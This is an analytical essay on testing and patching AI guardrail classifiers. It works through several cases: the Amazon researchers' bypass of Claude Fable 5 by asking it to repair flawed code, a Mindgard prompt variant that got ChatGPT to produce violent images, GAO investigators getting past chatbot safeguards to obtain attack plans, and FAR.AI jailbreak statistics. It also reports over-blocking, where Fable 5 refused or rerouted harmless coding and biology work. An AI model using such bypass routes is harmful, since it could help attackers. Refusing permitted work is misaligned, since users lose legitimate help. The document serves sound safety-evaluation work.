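Engineers try to reproduce the bypass. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they have to repeat the attack often enough to tell a reliable technique from a lucky answer. To judge how serious the bypass is, they also need to know what an attacker gains from it, which they can check by asking weaker models for the same thing.

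Lowering the filter's threshold is the quickest countermeasure, and retraining takes longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised one filter by rewriting the rules in its constitution, asking internal and external experts for comments, and retraining it on new data. Staff then checked that the filter still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research.

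The last step is to run the new filter on harmless requests to check for side effects. Outsiders can do some of this testing. The anonymous tester seconds0 did so in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, putting harmless exam questions to Claude Fable 5 and using an older Claude model as a control. The tester warns that a company can change a filter on its servers without changing the model, so any measured false-positive rate may soon be out of date.

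### Why a patch can be too narrow and too broad

For a linear probe, the simplest kind of filter, a little algebra shows what retraining does. Suppose developers label the reported attack *x′* as harmful and train on it. Ignoring the probe's constant term, one training step changes the logit *z* of any other text *x* by

$$\Delta z(x) = \eta\,\big(1 - p(x')\big)\,(x \cdot x')$$

Here η sets the size of the step, *p(x′)* is the attack's current score, and *x · x′* measures how similar the two texts' activations are. The more a text resembles the attack, the more its score moves.

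In the invented example below, the threshold is 0.5. Training raises the logit of the reported attack by 4 and the logits of the other attacks in proportion to their similarity to it.

| Request | Similarity to reported attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported attack | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Close variant of it | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Different attack | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
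| Harmless request that resembles the attack | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

After the patch, the filter blocks the reported attack and a close variant but still misses a different attack. It also blocks a harmless request that used to pass easily. Developers can lower the filter's score for that request by adding similar harmless requests to the training data, but this works less well the more closely the request resembles the attack.

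Lowering the threshold to 0.19 instead would have caught all three attacks and let that harmless request through. But it would also have blocked every harmless request that scores between 0.19 and 0.5, whatever its subject, and harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks.

Filters built on whole language models are more complicated, but a patch that changes the filter's score for one text still tends to change its scores for similar texts. Similarity here depends on how the filter represents the texts, so a change that a person would barely notice can be enough for an attack to escape the patch.

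### The ChatGPT image prompt

OpenAI may have patched a bypass in June 2026 without blocking close variants of it. According to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a reprint of a BBC report, the British startup Mindgard slightly altered a widely shared joke prompt and got ChatGPT to make sexualised and graphically violent images. When the BBC asked, OpenAI said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt. Mindgard found that further small changes still worked.

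Mindgard suspects that OpenAI added a fairly simple classifier without changing the model's underlying tendency. This is an outsider's guess, and a retrained filter could also have missed the new wording. Mindgard sells security testing for AI products, so it has a commercial reason to publicize both the original failure and an inadequate fix.

Mindgard says the open-ended prompt didn't specify a subject, so an input filter would have had little to detect. But Malwarebytes, another security company, notes that OpenAI's documentation also describes a model that checks finished images before users see them. That check should depend much less on the wording of the prompt, so its failure is harder to explain. Malwarebytes also reports that OpenAI had apparently not answered a report Mindgard sent in May.

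### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

The most disruptive patch so far followed a much milder result. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has much stronger guardrails, meant to keep that ability from the general public.

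Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's guardrails. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

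Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris and Anthropic may be describing the same output, since a good way to test a repair is to try to trigger the original flaw.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called government officials on the evening of Thursday, 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

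On Friday, according to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes the log of a script that tried the model about once a minute and stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m.

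According to Nolan, this was the first time the US government used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organizations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier trained to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report.

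### Was it a serious bypass?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, previously known flaws. It argued that recalling models over findings like these would essentially stop every leading company from releasing new ones.

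Anthropic later tested other models on the material in the report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, although it reviewed the report with Amazon and the government.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, made most of the government's public case. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei declined. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated and was "overly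 confident".

Semafor also reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor couldn't establish the basis for this suspicion, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

The accounts of Amodei's response may be less contradictory than they sound. He reportedly argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow, and an administration official says hours of talks failed to persuade the company to pull the model. To officials who wanted the model offline that day, arguing about severity would have amounted to a refusal. But the people describing these calls all have an interest in how their own side looks.

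More than 100 security specialists sided with Anthropic, backing an open letter led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. According to SC Media, they argued that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws and that the bypass only enabled secure code review. Moussouris says the colleagues who signed hadn't read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore better evidence of how much defenders value the model than of what the researchers did with it.

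Moussouris, who had read the report, argued that no one could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was about half right. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company doesn't say how many more. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier handles others.

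Even if the government accepted all of Anthropic's comparisons with weaker models, it could still worry. If a change of wording got Fable 5 to do a harmless task it was supposed to refuse, another change might get it to do a dangerous one.

### The safety margin

Anthropic responds that it had deliberately drawn the boundary far from the dangerous tasks. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. Suppose a request for a working chain of exploits scores 0.9, and a good disguise lowers the score to 0.6. The disguised request would get past a filter with a threshold of 0.8, but not one with a threshold of 0.5. The lower threshold would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8.

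A disguise that lowers a routine request's score from 0.6 to 0.3 would get past the lower threshold but would fail on the exploit chain. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and puts Amazon's technique in that category. A narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one dangerous behaviour, is less serious in Anthropic's view than a universal jailbreak.

This reasoning holds only if a disguise doesn't lower the scores of dangerous requests much more than those of routine ones, and studying routine requests can't establish that. Independent testing gives the reasoning some support, since FAR.AI searched known techniques in July and found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But that was after the patch, so the result can't establish what an attacker could have done in June.

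In July, Anthropic published more detail about what its classifiers should block: prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits. They allow much low-risk dual-use work, including finding flaws that other tools can already find, but block a large fraction of it as part of the safety margin. They should allow benign work, such as fixing known flaws and debugging.

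Part of Amazon's test code contained that kind of flaw. A patch for the bypass therefore had to tell the technique apart from ordinary repairs that the company wants to allow, and the extra false positives suggest that the new classifier can't always do so.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Much of the dispute was about how severe the bypass was, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure severity. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

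| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public |

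In the July draft, assessors add the four scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it because no quick fix exists, or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have rated as severe, on the draft's assumption that no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

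Under these rules, the argument over Fable 5 depends almost entirely on capability gain. The technique needed little skill with language models, although the test scripts took manual work, and press coverage soon made it easy to discover. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the bypass is CJS-0 regardless of how easy it was to use or discover. If the technique gave attackers even a modest new ability, the other criteria could raise its level considerably.

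Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools helps developers decide what to fix first, because an attacker whom one model refuses can often use another. But the comparison is a poor measure of total danger. When a company releases a stronger model with weak guardrails, jailbreaks of other models score lower, even though attackers can now do more. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model also has an incentive to conclude that weaker models can do the same things.

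An industry-wide version could reduce that second problem if outsiders did the scoring. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic according to Kumari's *Explained*, has released a first version of its own framework. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but couldn't confirm that Anthropic was involved. The Forum grades four comparable criteria from zero to three and also gives the most weight to capability gain. It stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero may still need attention under a company's ordinary policies. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

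### What over-blocking costs

Fable 5 blocked a lot of harmless work even before the patch. At launch, Anthropic said that its guardrails triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. If a session has 20 requests and blocks are independent, 5% of sessions is about one request in 390. The rate was far higher for some kinds of work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused some of the independent evaluators' prompts or passed them to an older model, including every prompt from a test called ProgramBench.

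A blocked request usually gets a weaker answer instead of none. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic had originally planned to silently give worse answers to people who wanted help training advanced language models. Within days of the launch, it switched to notifying these users and rerouting their requests too because of the backlash, according to Understanding AI. Notifying users also makes over-blocking easier to correct, since they can't report a false positive they don't know about.

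After Fable 5 returned in July, some users complained that it restricted coding more than before and blocked basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. (The newsletter discloses that Andrew Ng, who helps run it, is on Amazon's board.) The biology blocks were mostly intentional. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it believed Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

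The retrained biology filter, released on 7 August, reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mainly for everyday health questions, teaching and clinical work. Unlike raising the threshold, retraining can change which requests score highest, so in principle it can reduce both false alarms and missed harmful requests. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmful requests the new filter misses compared with the old one, so readers can't tell how much of the reduction came from greater accuracy and how much from a more permissive filter.

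Professional research in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to the weaker model. Verifying who these specialists are may help them more than a better classifier would. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage cyberattack exercises, five times each. With the standard guardrails, the filters blocked all 50 runs at the first prompt. With the settings for verified defenders, they blocked 46 runs, and the other four succeeded. With the settings for approved penetration testers, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

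## Why the tested system and the product behave differently

When developers test a guardrail, they test one configuration, which includes a particular model version, system prompt and set of thresholds. The product people use may have a different configuration, either because it changed after the test or because the test left out part of it. The test scores may then not apply.

### Models, prompts and thresholds

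Updating the main model can break a filter even if the filter itself hasn't changed. Linear probes are especially vulnerable, because developers fit a probe's weights to the activations of one version of the model. Suppose a probe reads two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and a harmful request produces activations of 1.5 and 1. The logit is 2, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.88. If the same request produces activations of 0.5 and 2 after an update, the logit is −1 and the score is 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught the request before the update but misses it afterward. Developers can retrain the probe for the new version, but they then need to test it again.

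A product may use the same model that was tested but with a different system prompt. Businesses that build on someone else's model usually write their own system prompt, and a tutoring company might tell the model to answer every question as fully as it can. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its claude.ai prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, so a product without them may lose some of that benefit. Other settings can matter as much. Guard models can be sensitive to the wording of their own instructions, and turning off reasoning mode roughly doubled the success rate of multi-turn attacks on one Grok model.

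Operators may also change a filter's threshold after launch, perhaps because users complain about refusals. In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful requests, 70 score above 0.8, 20 score between 0.5 and 0.8, and 10 score lower. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the filter's detection rate from 90% to 70%. A developer who monitored only the AUC wouldn't notice the drop, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

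The first Constitutional Classifiers had a similar mismatch, since the human attackers tested only the prototype, which was too strict to release.

### The app, the API and added tools

Many companies offer the same model through an app and through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send prompts directly to the model. If the company attaches a filter only to the app, API customers have to add their own or do without. Suppose the model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests, and the app's filter catches 18 of those answers. App users would receive two harmful answers, and an API customer without a filter would receive all 20.

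A test can also make a product look less safe than it is. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra and Cisco's tests of 15 closed models left out the filters that surround the models in finished products. The failure rates from these tests probably overstate how often users of those products would get a harmful answer.

Harmful text can also enter the system through files and images. A filter that scores only typed text can't detect instructions in an uploaded photograph unless other software extracts the words first. A developer could test the filter on thousands of typed prompts without discovering this.

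Tools add the weaknesses of ordinary software. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections in the product blocked them. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

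Testing the language model alone would not have revealed the software flaws. Conventional security testers might have found them but dismissed them as harmless, as CAISI initially did.

### Limits on delay

A filter can take several seconds per prompt in a laboratory, but in a product, any check that must finish before the answer appears makes the user wait longer. Suppose a large filter takes 0.4 seconds and a small one 0.05, and the operator allows 0.1. The operator has to use the small filter, even if the published test results are for the large one. The small filter can be much worse at catching harmful prompts. In Bassani and Sanchez's tests, the small version of Llama Guard 3 missed more than twice as many harmful prompts with typos as the larger version did.

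An operator can avoid making users wait for the filter by showing the answer while the filter checks it. If the model generates *r* tokens per second and the filter is *L* seconds behind, the user has received *rL* tokens by the time the filter returns a result. At 50 tokens per second and a two-second lag, that is 100 tokens, or about 75 English words. The app can delete them from the screen, but the user may have read or copied them.

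A tester who looked only at the saved conversation might then find no harmful text and count the attack as blocked. To measure what a user receives, the tester has to record the answer as it arrives.

Holding the text back for two seconds would close this gap. The user would wait two seconds longer for the first word, and the rest would arrive at the usual speed. A filter that scores every token as the model writes it has a much shorter lag, but it can still let the opening of a harmful answer through, because the evidence of harm may build gradually.

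### When the filter times out

Filters sometimes crash or take too long. The operator has to decide in advance whether the product will then let the exchange through unchecked (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed).

The table uses the same invented service as before, with 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and a filter that normally catches 90% of the harmful ones. Harmful and harmless exchanges are assumed to be equally likely to go unchecked.

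| | Timeouts on 0.1% of a day's exchanges | Complete outage for one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges without a check | 10,000 | about 417,000 |
| Failing open: extra harmful exchanges let through | 0.09 | about 4 |
| Failing closed: extra harmless exchanges refused | about 10,000 | about 417,000 |

When timeouts are scattered, failing open lets through about one extra harmful exchange every 11 days. Failing closed raises the number of harmless exchanges refused from about 5,000 a day to 15,000. On these figures, failing closed is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is more than about 110,000 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. That could be true of help with a biological weapon, but it seems unlikely for a rude joke.

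Real timeouts are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Long inputs generally take longer to check, and many attacks are long. If a filter detects a share *d* of the harmful exchanges it checks, and a share *t* of harmful exchanges time out, a product that fails open has a true detection rate of

$$d_{\text{open}} = d\,(1-t)$$

If a filter catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it checks but lets through any that time out, it catches 89.9% overall when 0.1% of harmful exchanges time out, but 45% when half do. Attackers who discovered this would have a reason to cause more timeouts. Failing closed, which means blocking any exchange that times out, removes that incentive, but it also lets someone who overloads the filter make the product refuse everyone.

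In a cascade, a lightweight first stage passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter. If the stronger filter goes down, the operator can refuse only those exchanges. Anthropic's linear probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so an hour's outage on the invented service would cause about 23,000 refusals instead of 417,000. The product would still catch at least as many harmful exchanges as usual, because the second stage can normally block only what the first stage escalates. The probe is also less likely to time out, because it adds very little computation to the main model's.

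Ordinary tests can hide the effects of slow or failed filter checks by waiting for every score or by dropping failed checks from the results. Suppose a filter times out on 50 of 1,000 harmful prompts and catches 855 of the other 950. Leaving out the timeouts gives a detection rate of 90%, but a product that lets prompts through when the filter times out would catch only 85.5%.

### The GAO's covert tests

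In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out inquiries for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as the public used them. These were the four most-used platforms that April. GAO's report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), is dated 16 October and came out on 18 November. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested it, plans an early hearing on AI safety in the new Congress.

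GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each of two hypothetical attacks and asked for information that would help plan them. It ran the test once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the developers didn't know about the tests. GAO withheld its prompts and didn't say which platform produced which result.

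Safeguards triggered on all four platforms, refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators got around them with common techniques and obtained usable information from every platform in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable.

GAO assessed whether the information could help with planning, and didn't claim that an attack would succeed. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* adds that the outputs contained errors, and that GAO changed some of its checks for safety reasons and didn't test every instruction. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. This makes it hard to tell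 how much of each plan came from the chatbot.

Some of the safeguards acted too late. One company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, which might happen if a product shows answers before checking them. IBTimes UK reports that GAO couldn't determine whether these removals were safety measures or errors.

### Good answers and a bad outcome

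According to FedScoop, Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said one company had classified more than 300 of the investigators' prompts. About a third had received benign answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections to something less harmful. By the company's count, the safeguards worked almost every time, but Walsh said GAO still got the information it wanted.

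OpenAI reviewed 325 responses from the tests and said that three fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, about 0.9% of the responses failed. A developer that measured the share of acceptable responses would then score ChatGPT above 99%, while GAO counted the whole test as a failure.

A model can respond acceptably to most requests and still help an attacker, who may need only a few bad answers. Answers that comply with a company's policy can also contribute to a harmful plan when someone combines them. The share of acceptable responses helps show how the model handles individual requests, but it is a poor estimate of what a persistent user can obtain.

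### The limits of four tests

Anthropic objected that the tests couldn't be used to compare products because the platforms weren't all tested on the same scenario. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed, and also accepted that its tests were too few for statistical significance and covered only one point in time. If attempts like these worked half the time, four tests would all succeed once in 16. The tests show that all four products could fail, but their failure rates could be well below 100%.

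GAO's tests also had no comparison group working without a chatbot. Anthropic pointed out that the tests therefore couldn't measure uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could find or work out without it. A fair test would give similar people the same task, let half of them use a chatbot and the other half only a search engine, and compare the results.

GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Yet in its online summary, GAO wrote that the information wasn't new but that the platforms assembled it within hours instead of "weeks or months". That comparison is an estimate, because the investigators measured the hours but not how long the same work would take with a search engine.

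The age of the models limits the findings too. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. All four companies say their safeguards have improved since. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who called the tested version of ChatGPT older and said the company had since made considerable safety improvements, including with its GPT-6 models.

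OpenAI offered some evidence for this by using GPT-6 Astra to rerun the requests that had produced the 325 responses. It reported more refusals and safer alternatives. According to FedScoop, OpenAI said the new model refused the prompts that had led to the three unacceptable responses. GAO's report contains no independent confirmation of these results.

Even an independent rerun would be an easier test than the original. GAO's investigators could read each answer before choosing the next prompt, while a rerun sends prompts written for a different model. If GPT-6 Astra refuses an early request, the later ones may no longer make sense, and a real user would try something else. The rerun is therefore a fixed list of old attacks, and good results on such lists have been weak evidence that a model can withstand attackers who adapt. A good result would still suggest that the particular failures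 GAO found are now less likely.

### Moderation that depends on the account

SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, replied that its moderation policies vary between accounts, and that the paid, US-based accounts GAO had used carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. This implies that GAO tested Grok under less strict moderation than some users get.

Setting a higher flagging threshold for paid accounts than for free ones can make statistical sense. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful on free accounts and one in a million on paid accounts, and the same filter catches 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. About 1.8% of its flags would be correct on free accounts, but only about 0.18% on paid ones. For each harmful exchange caught, the operator would annoy ten times as many customers on paid accounts as on free ones.

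Moderating paid accounts less strictly has a weakness, because attackers can subscribe too. Once they learn that a subscription brings looser moderation, more of them will buy one, and a paid account will be weaker evidence that the user is honest. An attacker who needs only one account can probably afford it.

SpaceXAI's explanation doesn't establish that this policy caused Grok's failure. The other three products also gave usable information, and Grok might have done so on a stricter account after a few more hours. Testing the same requests on free and paid accounts would show how much difference the policy makes. Until someone does that, a good result on a free account is weak evidence of how Grok will behave on a paid one.

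Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes SpaceXAI's statement that it has since improved Grok's training, moderation and configuration so that the model refuses harmful requests even when the intent is hidden. With several changes made at once, a better score in a repeat of GAO's test wouldn't show which one had helped.

### What covert and laboratory tests can find

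A covert test measures the configuration that customers use, including any filter that times out, any text that appears too early and any setting left off by mistake. The company can't prepare for the test or give the tester special treatment. UK AISI attacked two deployed classifiers from accounts that were exempt from bans, whereas GAO's investigators risked losing their accounts and so could also observe how the companies responded to a suspicious user.

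An outsider usually can't tell why a product failed. When GAO got a harmful answer, the filter might have scored the answer too low, timed out, or never checked it. In a laboratory, researchers can record every score, switch off one layer at a time, and repeat the same attack hundreds of times. They can also run harmless prompts as a control and compare an old model with a new one under identical conditions.

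Secrecy also makes failures harder to repair. GAO withheld its prompts from the public so that nobody could reuse them, but ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. According to Scripps News, Anthropic was still asking in its October letter for any further detail that would help it reproduce the results.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent combined parts of both approaches. OpenAI gave the team early access so it could learn how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released product. This let CAISI find a weakness that depended on several parts of the product working together, and OpenAI could learn how the attack worked. But because OpenAI knew about the testing, the exercise couldn't show whether the company would have noticed a stranger doing the same thing.

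## How to test guardrails before release

A developer can design a test for each of the failures described so far. The order matters, because scores for one configuration may not apply to another, and a detection rate means little until the developer has decided how many false positives are acceptable. A reasonable plan has eight steps:

1. Fix the configuration. Write down the model version, system prompt, thresholds, tools and reasoning setting, and decide what the product does when a filter times out. If any of these change later, repeat the tests that the change could affect.
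2. Set the threshold on real harmless traffic, because the false positive rate depends on what users actually type.
3. Test on whole data sources that supplied no training data, because a random split can hide shortcuts.
4. Rewrite the harmful requests with typos, veiled wording, encodings and other languages. Rewrite harmless requests in the same ways, to expose filters that flag anything unusual.
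5. Test whole conversations. Include attacks spread over several messages, and measure drift by sending the same sensitive message after short and long harmless conversations.
6. Give skilled testers time, and let them see the system's answers so that they can adapt. Defences with near-zero attack success rates on fixed lists have failed against such testers.
7. Attack the finished product through every route a customer can use, including files, tools and the API. Make filters time out on purpose, and record answers as they arrive.
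8. Run a shadow deployment, and keep measuring after launch.

Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic published a paper on 13 November 2026 about gaps in current safety tests. Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real use, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

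### Measuring false positives

Many public test sets contain only harmful prompts. Red Hat, a software company, warns in *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) that a filter that blocks everything gets a perfect score on such a set. The guide compares a filter that searches for fixed text patterns with a small trained classifier, using a roughly even mix of safe and risky prompts. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published share of safe prompts that each filter allowed.

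| | Pattern filter | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51% | 89% |
| Detection rate | 17% | 82% |
| False positive rate | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Median delay | 14 ms | 45 ms |
| Delay that 5% of checks exceed | 21 ms | 294 ms |

The classifier is clearly better at telling the prompts apart, but a 2.3% false positive rate would mean about 230,000 wrong flags a day on the invented service with 10 million exchanges. The median delay is also misleading. It makes the classifier look about three times slower, but its slowest checks take about 14 times as long as the pattern filter's. If the operator allowed 100 milliseconds per check, more than 5% of the classifier's checks would time out. (The tests ran on a laptop, so the delays would be different on a server.)

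Two filters' detection rates are comparable only at the same false positive rate. Suppose filter A catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, while filter B catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.1%. B may be the better filter. To find out, the tester has to raise A's threshold until it also flags only 0.1% of harmless requests, then measure A's detection rate again.

To compare their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of both their older paired design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In the first week on live traffic, the older design refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%. The two protected different Claude models, so the traffic may have differed. A developer can use a public collection to set the initial threshold, but has to check the refusal rate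 again on its own traffic.

That check needs a lot of traffic. To estimate a rate *p* to within a fraction *r* of its true value, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96}{r}\right)^2 \frac{1-p}{p}$$

exchanges. For a rate of 0.05% and a margin of one fifth, that is about 190,000. The precision depends almost entirely on the number of flags, which in this case is about 96. A test with 5,000 exchanges would produce only two or three flags on average, and about one such test in 12 would produce none.

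The invented service handles 190,000 exchanges in less than half an hour, but traffic from half an hour on a weekday morning isn't typical of the whole week. The formula also assumes that exchanges are independent, but false flags cluster on particular users. If each user contributes *m* exchanges and the correlation between flags for the same user is ρ, the tester needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many exchanges. With 10 exchanges per user and a correlation of 0.3, that is 3.7 times the original number, or about 710,000.

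### What zero successes can show

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to break a guardrail and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. A rate above 1% is therefore unlikely, but anything below it is compatible with the result. In general, after *n* attempts without a success, the upper limit with 95% confidence is about

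$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three thousand clean attempts would lower the limit to 0.1%. Even this might not be enough for a product that attackers can query thousands of times.

The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's comparison of leading models. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. It tested each model with 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

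| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

By the rule above, zero successes in 1,000 random attempts means that up to 0.3% of the combinations might work. If the sample was representative of the whole pool, the pool could still contain up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

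The choice of attacks matters at least as much as the number. A developer who tried 50 random combinations on Gemini 3.1 Pro would have had a 40% chance of finding nothing, but would almost certainly have found several universal jailbreaks with 50 of the expert's combinations. But the two methods' success rates were closely correlated across models and subjects, which suggests that the expert mostly exploited the same weak areas as the random search. A low-effort random search may therefore be a good way to decide where experts should focus.

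The team left out attacks that adapt to the target because they cost too much to run at this scale, so the two clean results don't cover those attacks. The tests also used plain chat requests without tools. Most ran at high reasoning settings, which generally make models harder to jailbreak, so the results may not hold at lower settings.

### Comparing two red-teaming campaigns

Anthropic's exchange classifier had about half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per query as its older paired design, but both rates come from small counts. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each true rate under that assumption.

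| Design | Vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Cascade with linear probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals for the first two designs overlap almost completely. Designs can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to test the difference directly. If both designs were equally strong, the exchange classifier should have had about 25% of the 15 vulnerabilities, because it received about 25% of the queries. It would have had two or fewer by chance about one time in four. The same calculation comparing the older design with the final one gives about one in seven.

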